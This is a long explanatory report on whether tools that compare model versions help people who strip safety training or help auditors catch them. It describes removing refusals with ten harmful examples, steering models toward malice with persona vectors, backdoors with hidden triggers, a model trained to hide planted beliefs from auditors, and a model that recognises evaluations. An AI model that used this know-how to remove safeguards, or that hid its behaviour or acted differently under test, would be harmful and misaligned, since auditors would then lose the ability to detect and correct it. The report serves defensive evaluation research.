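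Separating the two worries matters because they can lead to opposite policies. Sharing findings only with a few leading AI companies would keep them from most malicious tuners, but would give them to the organisations best able to build more powerful models. People who hold these worries also disagree about which research is dangerous. Some forum writers who fear faster progress consider interpretability safer when it comes with a way to steer the model, since steering gives people more control. For someone worried about misuse, the ability to steer is the most dangerous part.

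The worry about progress applies only weakly to output comparison tools. A developer can learn little about building a more capable model from a list of words that became more common after an update.

### The argument that openness protects more than it endangers

People who favour openness point out that dual-use technologies rarely help attackers and defenders equally. Research on walls mainly helps defenders, while research on making viruses more dangerous mainly helps attackers. Some writers on AI safety have borrowed this idea from biosecurity and argue that interpretability has a defender's advantage. The original argument is that interpretability does more for safety than for raw capability, but the same reasoning applies to misuse. A tool has a defender's advantage against harmful tuning if it helps people find and repair harmful changes more than it helps others make and hide them.

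One reason to expect such an advantage is that the two sides begin with different knowledge. A harmful tuner chose the training examples and knows what they are for. Customers receive a finished model and may not know that it has changed, since providers sometimes update models without telling anyone. A tool that describes the change is therefore more informative to customers than to the tuner, who already knew part of what it reports. MNEME, for example, works without the fine-tuning data. This is a great help to outside auditors, who usually lack that data, but a tuner already has it.

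Openness also lets people correct one another's mistakes, and Barez and colleagues describe a case where this happened twice. In 2023 researchers explained how small neural networks had learned to perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. If the first explanation had concerned a safety mechanism and stayed inside one company, people might still be relying on it.

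Barez and colleagues conclude that dual use is a challenge for responsible deployment and evaluation, not "a justification for restricting interpretability research itself". They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness allows scrutiny, replication and the discovery of failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They compare interpretability with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses and also produce knowledge that real attackers could use.

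They do, however, advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour, to withhold it when necessary, and to let developers fix a weakness before describing it in public. This advice is consistent with their conclusion if the research and the general methods stay open while a few specific findings do not. But they concede by it that some knowledge about models is too dangerous to publish, which is part of what the other side claims. The two sides still disagree about how much knowledge is that dangerous.

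Writers who argue for a defender's advantage similarly concede that the advantage is clearer for general methods than for a detailed understanding of one phenomenon. A general comparison tool can help an auditor who does not yet know what to look for, whereas a precise account of one model's refusals may be most useful to someone who wants to defeat them.

### What each argument depends on

Someone who tunes a model to cause harm knows the change they intended but not its side effects, so the claim that they already know about the change is only partly true. For example, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code did not intend it to become deceptive in ordinary conversation, but it did. A harmful tuner in their position would also learn something from a comparison tool.

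However, side effects hardly matter to someone who wants a harmful model for private use and has nobody to hide it from. The premise about side effects therefore applies mainly to tuners who distribute a model or sell access to it, and the danger depends on how common such tuners are.

The premise that a tool shortens each trial is probably true, but the saving may be small. Suppose that each trial takes t hours of training and c hours of checking, and that a share p of trials succeeds. If the trials are independent, the expected time to the first success is

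(t + c) / p

With six hours of training, two hours of checking and a success rate of one in five, this comes to 40 hours. A tool that halves the checking time reduces the total to 35 hours. If the tool also raises the success rate to two in five by helping the tuner choose the next change, the total falls to 17.5 hours. In this invented example, saving checking time matters much less than learning what to change. An output comparison tool mostly saves checking time. Internal methods might help a tuner learn what to change, if understanding a mechanism gives control over it.

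Quirke's experiments show that someone can know that a component matters, and what information it holds, without being able to use it to redirect the model. In one open-weight model, he found an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that seemed important for arithmetic with clock times. Removing a small set of heads led by this one damaged the model's answers, and restoring this head's values in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The selected heads also held readable information about the task. He then copied the head's values from an addition problem into a subtraction problem to see whether the model would add instead. The score for the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control test where the two problems called for the same operation. The copied values had therefore shifted the scores without carrying over the instruction to add. This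 kind of failure would hinder an attacker, but also someone trying to repair a fault. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and all three models were fairly small.

The argument for openness has a similar difficulty. It assumes that the tools help defenders, but Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools gave no clear gain to AI agents that investigate other models. If the tools are too weak to help an auditor, they may also be too weak to help an attacker, in which case publishing them does little good or harm. The argument also assumes that people will use the tools, since a freely available comparison tool doesn't protect customers who install updates without running it.

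People can also use a public tool to practise evading it. If a check catches 90% of harmful versions of a model, someone who can run it in private can keep making versions until one passes, which would take ten attempts on average if the attempts were independent. The 90% figure would then apply only to people who don't know about the check. Defenders can respond by publishing the software but keeping their test prompts secret, or by using several unrelated checks. Barez and colleagues recommend using several independent safeguards and testing them against attackers assumed to know those safeguards fully.

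A simple calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose that A people attempt harmful tuning, a share s of them succeed, and defenders catch a share d of the resulting models in time. The number of harmful models that escape is

A × s × (1 − d)

If there are 100 attempts, 50% succeed and 30% of those are detected, 35 models escape detection. Suppose publishing a tool raises the success rate to 60%. If it also raises the detection rate to 50%, 30 models escape, so publication has made people safer. If the detection rate rises only to 40%, 36 escape, and publication has done slight harm. If the tool also attracts new attempts, detection has to improve further to make up for them.

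Both sides can therefore be right about the direction of every effect and still disagree about whether to publish. Those who fear misuse have to show that the tools noticeably increase the number of successful attempts or help tuners escape detection, while those who favour openness have to show that defenders catch enough additional harmful models to outweigh this.

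## How much does understanding a model's changes add to harmful tuning?

The harm a published tool does depends partly on how many more people succeed at harmful tuning because of it. Marginal uplift measures this. If a share p₀ of the people who try would succeed without the tool, and a share p₁ succeed with it, the uplift is

U = p₁ − p₀

Suppose 90 people in 100 would succeed without the tool and 93 would succeed with it. All 93 used the tool, but only three succeeded because of it. Uplift can also mean saving time or money, or getting a better result.

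The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open-weight models. It defines the marginal risk of a release as the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It also warns that small increases can add up. Each new tool's marginal risk is measured against a baseline that includes all the earlier tools, so ten tools could each look harmless but together make harmful tuning much easier.

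How much this understanding adds also depends on who is doing the tuning. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and finds it clearer once researchers describe a particular person, with motives and resources. A tool might help a beginner a lot but add nothing for an expert who tunes models every week.

### What harmful tuning costs without a comparison tool

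Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known early result, from 2023, in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat on just ten harmful examples. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20. After the tuning, both models complied with most harmful requests, including kinds that the examples had not covered.

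Henderson and colleagues concluded that the tuning had removed the models' safety training and exposed behaviour that was already there, without teaching them anything new. Someone who only wants to remove safety training has little use for a tool that explains what changed, because the change is large and a few test questions will reveal it.

Those two models are now old, but open-weight models remain easy to alter. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, none with more than 8 billion parameters (essentially, weights). For each model and type of attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. An automatic evaluator rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether a reply complied with a harmful request and how specific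 and convincing it was. Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most harmful attack. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 and above.

The search needed only a harmfulness score and a general ability score, both from existing tests. It didn't require insight into how the models worked or what else had changed. The ability score mattered because when Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged might be of little practical use. So even someone who tunes a model without needing to deceive anybody has to care about some side effects, but an ordinary benchmark can reveal this one.

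Defences that developers add after a model's initial training mostly failed. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences made almost no difference to average harmfulness after an attack. In a separate test, a published model with one of these defences did better, and its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But its knowledge score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. Some defences worked well against a deliberately weakened attack, but a determined tuner would have no reason to use one.

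Fine-tuning services give the provider more control than releasing the weights does. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models that customers could tune without receiving the weights. A provider can inspect the training data, filter the tuned model's replies and repeat the safety training. Henderson and colleagues judged in 2024 that none of these measures was foolproof, and Hossain and colleagues cite later work in which harmful tuning got past the checks on training data. Still, every attempt through a service risks discovery, whereas someone with an open-weight model can keep trying in private.

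### Models that resist harmful tuning

A tuner who removes a model's safety training cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities.

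O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after the initial training, had typically failed within a few hundred. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage of filtering at about ten times, though they warn that it may also remove useful abilities.

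The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and one combined attack defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They point out that a model that only repeats search results probably adds little, because a person could read those results directly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

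Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical documents and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers it took to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one:

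| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

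Suppression multiplied the necessary tuning by twenty at the largest model size, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But a tuner would get through 2.09 million tokens in only about seven minutes at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' runs, which used a model almost seven times as large.

The two papers' results on filtering seem to conflict, since it withstood 305 million tokens of tuning in one and failed after 0.1 million in the other. The most likely reason is that they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical prose. A model can probably learn the style of research papers long before it learns their contents.

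### Why the cost of tuning cuts both ways

Harmful tuning is already easy, which limits how much any tool can add. Uplift cannot exceed 1 − p₀, so if 95% of attempts already succeed, even a perfect tool adds only five percentage points. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that p₀ is high for someone who wants an open-weight model to stop refusing. Many people don't need to do the tuning themselves. For *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues needed stories about malicious characters, which leading models often refused to write, so they used an open-weight model that someone else had already "uncensored" and put online.

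A tool could raise the success rate more on resistant models, in principle by up to 90 percentage points if only 10% of attempts succeed without it. Knowing what to change also becomes more valuable when each trial takes longer. If a trial took 17 hours of training, as in O'Brien and colleagues' test, plus a hypothetical two hours of checking, and one in five trials succeeded, the expected total would be 95 hours. Doubling the success rate would save 47.5 of those hours, while halving the checking time would save only five.

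Comparison tools probably do not supply that knowledge. When a filtered model fails, the tuner's problem is that the model lacks certain facts. A list of differences might confirm that those facts are still missing, but so would a few test questions, and neither would provide them. So the argument that resistance makes understanding more valuable is stronger for tools that show how to overcome the resistance than for tools that describe its effects.

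Filtering also protects against only some kinds of harm. It suits specialised knowledge, which appears in a limited set of documents. Traits such as cruelty or flattery are much harder to filter out because they appear throughout ordinary writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that an open-weight model had formed usable internal representations of such traits within the first 0.22% of its initial training, and that later safety training weakened their expression without erasing them. Someone who wants to give a model a harmful character may therefore be able to use representations it already has.

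### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are the best-documented example of a tool that can both limit and strengthen a harmful trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, in research associated with Anthropic. Each is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or malice.

To find one, a researcher starts with a description of the trait and writes two kinds of prompt, one that encourages the trait and one that encourages its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. One of the questions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used was what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. An LLM judge scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the software discards answers that fail to show the intended behaviour or make no sense. It then averages the internal values behind the remaining answers and subtracts one average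 from the other:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the average when the model shows the trait and h̄₋ the average when it shows the opposite. The result, v, is the persona vector. To use it, the software adds a multiple of v to the model's internal values h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using a negative α as a possible remedy when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait, since it requires no further training.

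Developers can also use the same vector as a warning sign during fine-tuning. If the model's activations drift along the direction for malice, they have a reason to look more closely, even if the replies still seem normal. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, persona vectors can predict the shifts in character that narrow fine-tuning causes, such as the broad misbehaviour of models trained to write insecure code. Adding the relevant vector induces the misbehaviour, and subtracting it suppresses it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering unsafe examples out of the training data as another protective use. Someone trying to make a model harmful could use the same method to select those examples.

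Steering a model toward harmful behaviour may even be easier than steering it toward harmless behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering of this kind with instructing the model in a prompt. Scores for hallucination (stating invented facts) were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and power seeking and sycophancy were also among the traits that gained most. For specific roles, such as a doctor or Marie Curie, steering did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting. The paper describes the ease of strengthening bad traits as a potential adversarial risk.

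However, someone with access to a model's internal values can usually fine-tune it too, so marginal uplift should be measured against fine-tuning rather than prompting. Steering looks less impressive by that comparison. In the main test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the vector for malice raised the average score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100, and the steered answers averaged only 56 out of 100 for coherence. They had kept the steering fairly gentle to preserve coherence, and some models responded more strongly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that the effectiveness of 36 vectors varied substantially by trait. Barez and colleagues add that a vector extracted from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks.

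Persona vectors might still help a harmful tuner in ways that these averages don't capture. Someone can use them to adjust the strength of a trait without retraining, and to combine several traits. People have also used interpretability findings to weaken models' refusals, so internal methods can help a harmful tuner in practice.

Some researchers withhold material because of this risk. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to audit open-weight models, withholds the vector for evil and the examples behind it, though the harmless material is planned for release. This is a limited obstacle to misuse, because the general method is public and needs little more than a description of the trait. But it does keep a tested, ready-made vector away from people who couldn't produce one themselves.

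### What output comparison could add

Most of this evidence concerns methods that can alter a model, which an output comparison tool cannot do. Barez and colleagues criticise purely behavioural methods because these can show that a safeguard failed but not which parts of the model were responsible. This is a drawback for an auditor who wants to repair the model, but it also limits what an attacker can learn. It would therefore be a mistake to count results for persona vectors as evidence that a tool such as Spotlight is dangerous.

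Output comparison is most likely to help with tuning that has to be narrow. A harmfulness score is enough to guide someone who wants a model to answer every harmful request. Making a model give biased advice on one subject while behaving normally on all others is harder, because no standard benchmark measures "normal" in every respect. A comparison tool could show the tuner that the model has also become ruder or started to write shorter answers. Customers of fine-tuning services could use such a tool too, because it needs only the model's outputs, which they can see, and not its internal values, which they can't.

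None of these studies measured how much an output comparison tool helps someone tune a model. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hedderich and colleagues, in which a correct hint helped people spot a difference between short texts, but those people weren't trying to change anything. It is therefore untested whether output comparison helps substantially with harmful tuning or doesn't help at all.

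### An experiment that could measure the uplift

Researchers could test both claims without making a harmful model by choosing a harmless trait that is hard to add without side effects. For example, participants could try to make a small open-weight model recommend trains whenever someone asks about travel, while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A tuner who wants biased advice on one subject and no other visible change faces a similar task.

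The researchers would assign participants at random to two groups. Both would get the same model, training software, computing budget and time limit, and could chat with their tuned models and run standard benchmarks. Only one group would also get an output comparison tool. The researchers would then compare the groups on three outcomes:

- **Time:** how many hours and training runs a participant needed to reach the target.
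- **Success:** whether the model recommended trains in, say, 90% of its answers to travel questions that the participant had never seen.
- **Side effects:** how much the model's other behaviour had changed, as judged by people who did not know which group had produced it.

The test for side effects should use secret prompts and a different method from the participants' tool. Otherwise, the group with the tool could remove only the changes the tool reports, and its model would appear to have fewer side effects than it does.

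*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that participants in the control group may get hold of the tool outside the test or share information with the other group. Ordinary chatbots pose a similar problem here, because anyone can paste in two batches of replies and ask how they differ. The best solution is to let both groups use chatbots, because marginal uplift is what a specialised tool adds to the things people already have, including chatbots.

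The study would also have to be fairly large. If the true success rates were 60% in the control group and 80% in the other group, the researchers would need about 80 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way, so a real gain of 20 points could easily be mistaken for chance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for describing in detail how people use the tool rather than designing such studies around statistical power. Those descriptions would help to explain a result, for instance by showing whether participants changed their training data after reading the list of differences. But showing that the uplift is too small to matter also requires a reasonably precise estimate of it.

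Two additions to the experiment would test the arguments about cost and control. A third group could receive persona vectors, to show whether internal methods give more uplift than descriptions of outputs. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a model trained to resist the change, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine. If understanding becomes more valuable as tuning becomes harder, the gap between the groups should widen.

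A harmless trait would still be an imperfect stand-in for a harmful one. Safety training does not oppose a preference for trains, and instilling that preference is less likely than training on insecure code to change unrelated behaviour. Participants would have fewer side effects to find and remove, so the experiment might understate how much a comparison tool helps someone with a harmful aim.

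## Do comparison tools reveal harmful changes that other checks miss?

Publishing a comparison tool makes people safer only if defenders use it to catch harmful models they would otherwise have missed. The evidence so far shows that these tools help find changes nobody expected, but tools that compare outputs don't help when the prompts never trigger the harmful behaviour. Most of this evidence comes from experiments where researchers deliberately changed a model and checked whether a tool could find the change. Few of these experiments also checked whether an ordinary benchmark or a short conversation would have found it.

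### A model that gives risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues ran three experiments with both their LLM-based and feature-based tools. Each tool generated hypotheses from replies to 1,000 prompts, and an LLM judge tested them on replies to 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of the 500 pairs of replies in which the judge detects the behaviour. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge attributes the behaviour to the right model. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

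The first experiment compared a small open-weight Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The LLM-based tool reported that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs) and an accuracy of 100%, meaning the judge attributed all 17 to the right model. Random guessing would have about a 1 in 131,000 chance of getting all 17 right. The true accuracy could still be somewhat lower, since this result is compatible with any figure above about 80%.

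Someone who read 20 of these pairs at random would have had an even chance of seeing no harmful advice. VibeCheck would probably have dropped the finding too, because the finding's average score of 0.034 is below VibeCheck's cut-off.

The feature-based tool described the same fault more broadly, as counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice that often sounded overconfident. The judge found this in 86 pairs and attributed 83 of them correctly. How often a harmful behaviour seems to occur therefore depends partly on how the tool describes it.

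The LLM-based tool also detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A regular user could have spotted that without a tool, and it would have been a good reason to look more closely. The experiment by Kempf and colleagues shows that a tool can find harmful advice without being told to look for it. However, they did not run a standard safety test on the same model, so it is unclear whether other checks would have missed the advice.

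### An assumption that the prompts did not bring out

In the second experiment, both tools missed the fine-tuned model's unstated assumption that its user was a woman and reported side effects of the training instead. The model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and, according to the LLM-based tool, invented more facts. An auditor would have learned that something was wrong with the model, but not what its training was for.

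Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The fine-tuned model did assume the user was female when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But an LLM rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal a user's assumed gender. The researchers collected 200 replies from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of the replies assumed a female user, and the original model did so about as often as the fine-tuned one. Even at 7%, the 57 prompts would account for only about four such replies among each model's original 1,000.

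The researchers also searched 19,855 prompts and tested the 513 that seemed most suitable, but still found no significant difference, so collecting more everyday prompts is not enough. An auditor who already suspected the assumption could write many questions about clothes and weddings, but would have less need of a tool for finding unexpected faults.

### Two versions of a Gemini model

The third experiment is the most realistic because nobody had planted differences for the tools to find. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. Both tools found differences, mainly in formatting, that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge detected the difference in tables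 in 11.4% of pairs, close to the counted increase of 13.2 percentage points, so its frequency estimate was reasonable in this case.

This is useful for a developer whose software can't display tables, but it reveals little about harm. The hypotheses were also less accurate than in the other two experiments, averaging 63% for the LLM-based tool and 72% for the feature-based tool, compared with more than 87% for both tools on the deliberately altered models. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the differences between the two Gemini versions were subtler or depended more on context.

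Researchers warn that comparison tools "have not been sufficiently stress-tested" to serve as audits on their own, though they may complement established evaluations. Frequency and accuracy describe only the hypotheses a tool produces, so a tool can score well on both and still miss the most dangerous change.

### Side effects that a yes-or-no test missed

Pope and colleagues compared their pipeline with a standard benchmark that presents statements and measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No". They directly edited the weights of Meta's Llama 3 8B to make ten changes to its factual knowledge, then ran both checks on the original and edited models. The edits barely changed the benchmark results. But when the pipeline compared full replies to prompts from the same collection, an average of 41 of its 135 hypotheses passed the statistical test.

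The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits was about Tirana, Albania's capital. The model also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception, which nobody had intended.

The finding about ethics is less certain than the one about Albania. The statistical test applies to whole hypotheses, which often combine several differences, so a hypothesis that mentioned both Albania and deception could pass because of Albania alone. An LLM then summarised the recurring themes, and Pope and colleagues did not test that summary separately. An auditor would have to check the model's attitude to deception with new prompts before relying on the finding about ethics.

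The choice of prompts also determined whether the pipeline found anything in another case, a model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, but an average of ten out of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects. The model had become vaguer and made more mistakes. The effect was mild. Given one reply from each model, the judge would have ranked them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

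Using several sets of prompts is affordable. Generating and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents, so the 200 hypotheses for one pair of models cost around $18.

### Traces in a model's internal values

Some methods depend less on provoking the harmful behaviour because they look for traces that training leaves in a model even when it processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference between the two models' internal values:

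δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

The researchers used software to translate δ into related words. They also steered the fine-tuned model in the direction of δ, which exaggerated what the model had learned. For example, when steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking turned its answers to unrelated questions into recipes.

An LLM agent used these internal results, along with up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, to infer what each model had been trained to do. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified the general purpose of the training 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent that had no internal results, even with 50 prompts. The first agent described the training correctly in detail 30% of the time, and the second 1%. This is some of the clearest evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal information that prompting alone misses.

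But only six of the 33 models had learned harmful advice, while 20 had learned false facts. When the agent had to rely on the comparison results without asking its own questions, it recognised the bad training data or the odd behaviour in three of the six harmful-advice models.

The test models were also unusually easy to diagnose. Their training examples all concerned one subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the topic and little else. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor substitutes for real ones. Developers' updates usually combine many kinds of data, so the 91% success rate probably overstates how well the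 method would work on them.

### Words that became more likely

A later method copes better with mixed training data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. For a token v, the difference is

Δ(v) = z_tuned(v) − z_original(v)

The software reads the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web passages. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after training, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score than before even in a passage about football, although the word remains far too unlikely to appear in the output.

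Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the earlier method on a small Qwen model trained on false facts about cakes, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and an agent given its list made better guesses about the training. It also worked on a model trained never to say the word "smile", where the list included "selfies" and "photographs".

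A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score replies during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in them. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. In an earlier exercise with the same 52 beliefs, some teams of auditors failed after tens of hours of work. A single pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs. At 12.5% of positions in the text, "chocolate" was among the 100 tokens with the largest increases.

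Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who didn't know them would have seen "chocolate" in a list that also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "to". From that word, the auditor could guess that something about chocolate had changed, but not that the model would put it in unsuitable recipes. The auditor would still know to ask about chocolate, so a list like this could help to choose prompts for an output comparison tool, which is where such tools are weakest.

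The results also depend on the text given to the models. A planted belief about colour words in Spanish appeared when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, and one about expressing probabilities as odds appeared when they used mathematics problems. Mixing ordinary web text into the training made pornographic words more likely in many cases, which an auditor could easily mistake for a deliberate change. The method also needs next-token scores from both models, which many providers do not release, and the models must divide text into tokens in the same way.

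### Making rare behaviour more common

The same difference in scores can make a rare behaviour frequent enough to observe. Researchers at Goodfire exaggerate the change between two versions of a model while it writes:

z_amplified = z_new + α (z_new − z_old)

Suppose training raises the odds of a harmful word from 1 to 1,000 to 4 to 1,000, a factor of four. With α = 3, the odds rise by another factor of 4³ = 64, to 256 to 1,000, and the model produces the word about one time in five. An auditor then needs only a handful of replies to see it.

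Goodfire applied this method to a small open model during post-training. The amplified model gave some harmful replies after only 5% of one training stage, so a developer could notice such a problem before the run ended. However, the prompt was an open request to say something harmful about a birthday party, and one of the replies labelled harmful only expressed a hope that the parents would forget the birthday. Finding harmful replies to such a request is much easier than finding dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of.

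Amplification also distorts how common a behaviour appears. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same α changes the scores by different amounts in different fine-tuned models. A failure in 20% of amplified replies could therefore have very different rates in normal use, and an auditor has to estimate the real rate separately. Kocher and colleagues add that strong amplification can make the text incoherent before the behaviour appears.

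### Predicting side effects from features

Kassem and colleagues tested whether MNEME, their tool for comparing internal features, could predict what fine-tuning had damaged. They first tested it on three models from which they had removed weapons-related knowledge. MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at predicting which subjects of a general knowledge test the models did worse on after the removal, compared with 47% for random guesses.

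On a similar test with a model trained on insecure code, MNEME's accuracy was again 92%, but its recall was only 63%, so it missed more than a third of the subjects on which the model had become worse. Accuracy can be high despite these misses because it also counts the subjects that MNEME correctly did not flag.

Three other tests asked whether MNEME detected harmful behaviour, and compared it with a guess by GPT-4o about what the training might have changed:

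| Training | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | 92.9% | 94.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives 50% for insecure code and 85% for harmless fine-tuning.) MNEME helped most where the harm was hard to foresee. It did not help with the harmless instructions, since GPT-4o did slightly better without examining the model.

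These results cannot show how often MNEME raises false alarms. For insecure code, its precision was 100%, and its accuracy and recall were both 68.2%. These figures are possible only if every test case was harmful, because correctly ignored harmless cases would have raised the accuracy above the recall. The figures for the other two tests follow the same pattern. A tool that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100% on all three measures. Kassem and colleagues also used known harmful prompts or replies to decide which features were relevant, and a real auditor might not have any.

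### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters or a particular topic. An output comparison tool will miss it unless one of the prompts includes the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built several backdoors into copies of a small Qwen model and compared ways of finding them without the trigger. When triggered, some copies complied with harmful requests, and another expressed a negative view of one person.

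The best method in the study subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy and finds the main directions of change in each layer. It then estimates how each direction would affect the model's final output, which produces a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. But every method tested failed on some backdoor or some attempt to evade it.

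Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words to look for in advance, which an auditor could not do. They therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods and do not claim to have built a complete detector.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparently successful detections also appeared in these controls. The methods had detected fine-tuning on those prompts, which the harmless models had also undergone. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had tested model diffing methods against such controls before, so some earlier successes may have the same weakness.

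*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. Some of its test models were trained on the same prompts in the same order and differed only in whether the training answers complied with harmful requests or refused them. The paper uses a collection of reference models to compute a score from changes in the weights. A score like this could help to screen for familiar kinds of harmful tuning, but it would not provide a written description of an unexpected change.

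### Use by developers before release

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has used model diffing on its own models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) has sections on comparing internal values at different stages of training and on amplifying differences in token scores. Anthropic used model diffing to track how the model's tendency to recognise evaluations emerged during training. It also suppressed the internal signs of this awareness and tested how the model then behaved. Internal comparison gave Anthropic evidence that its other checks could not, since a benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model behaves well because it recognises the test.

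Developers also compare versions using measures they have chosen in advance. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 against Sonnet 4.6, it found that the newer model resisted misuse better and was less sycophantic, but gave slightly more replies that were excessively discouraging or moralising. Ordinary metrics can therefore reveal unwelcome changes too, but only those that someone has thought to measure.

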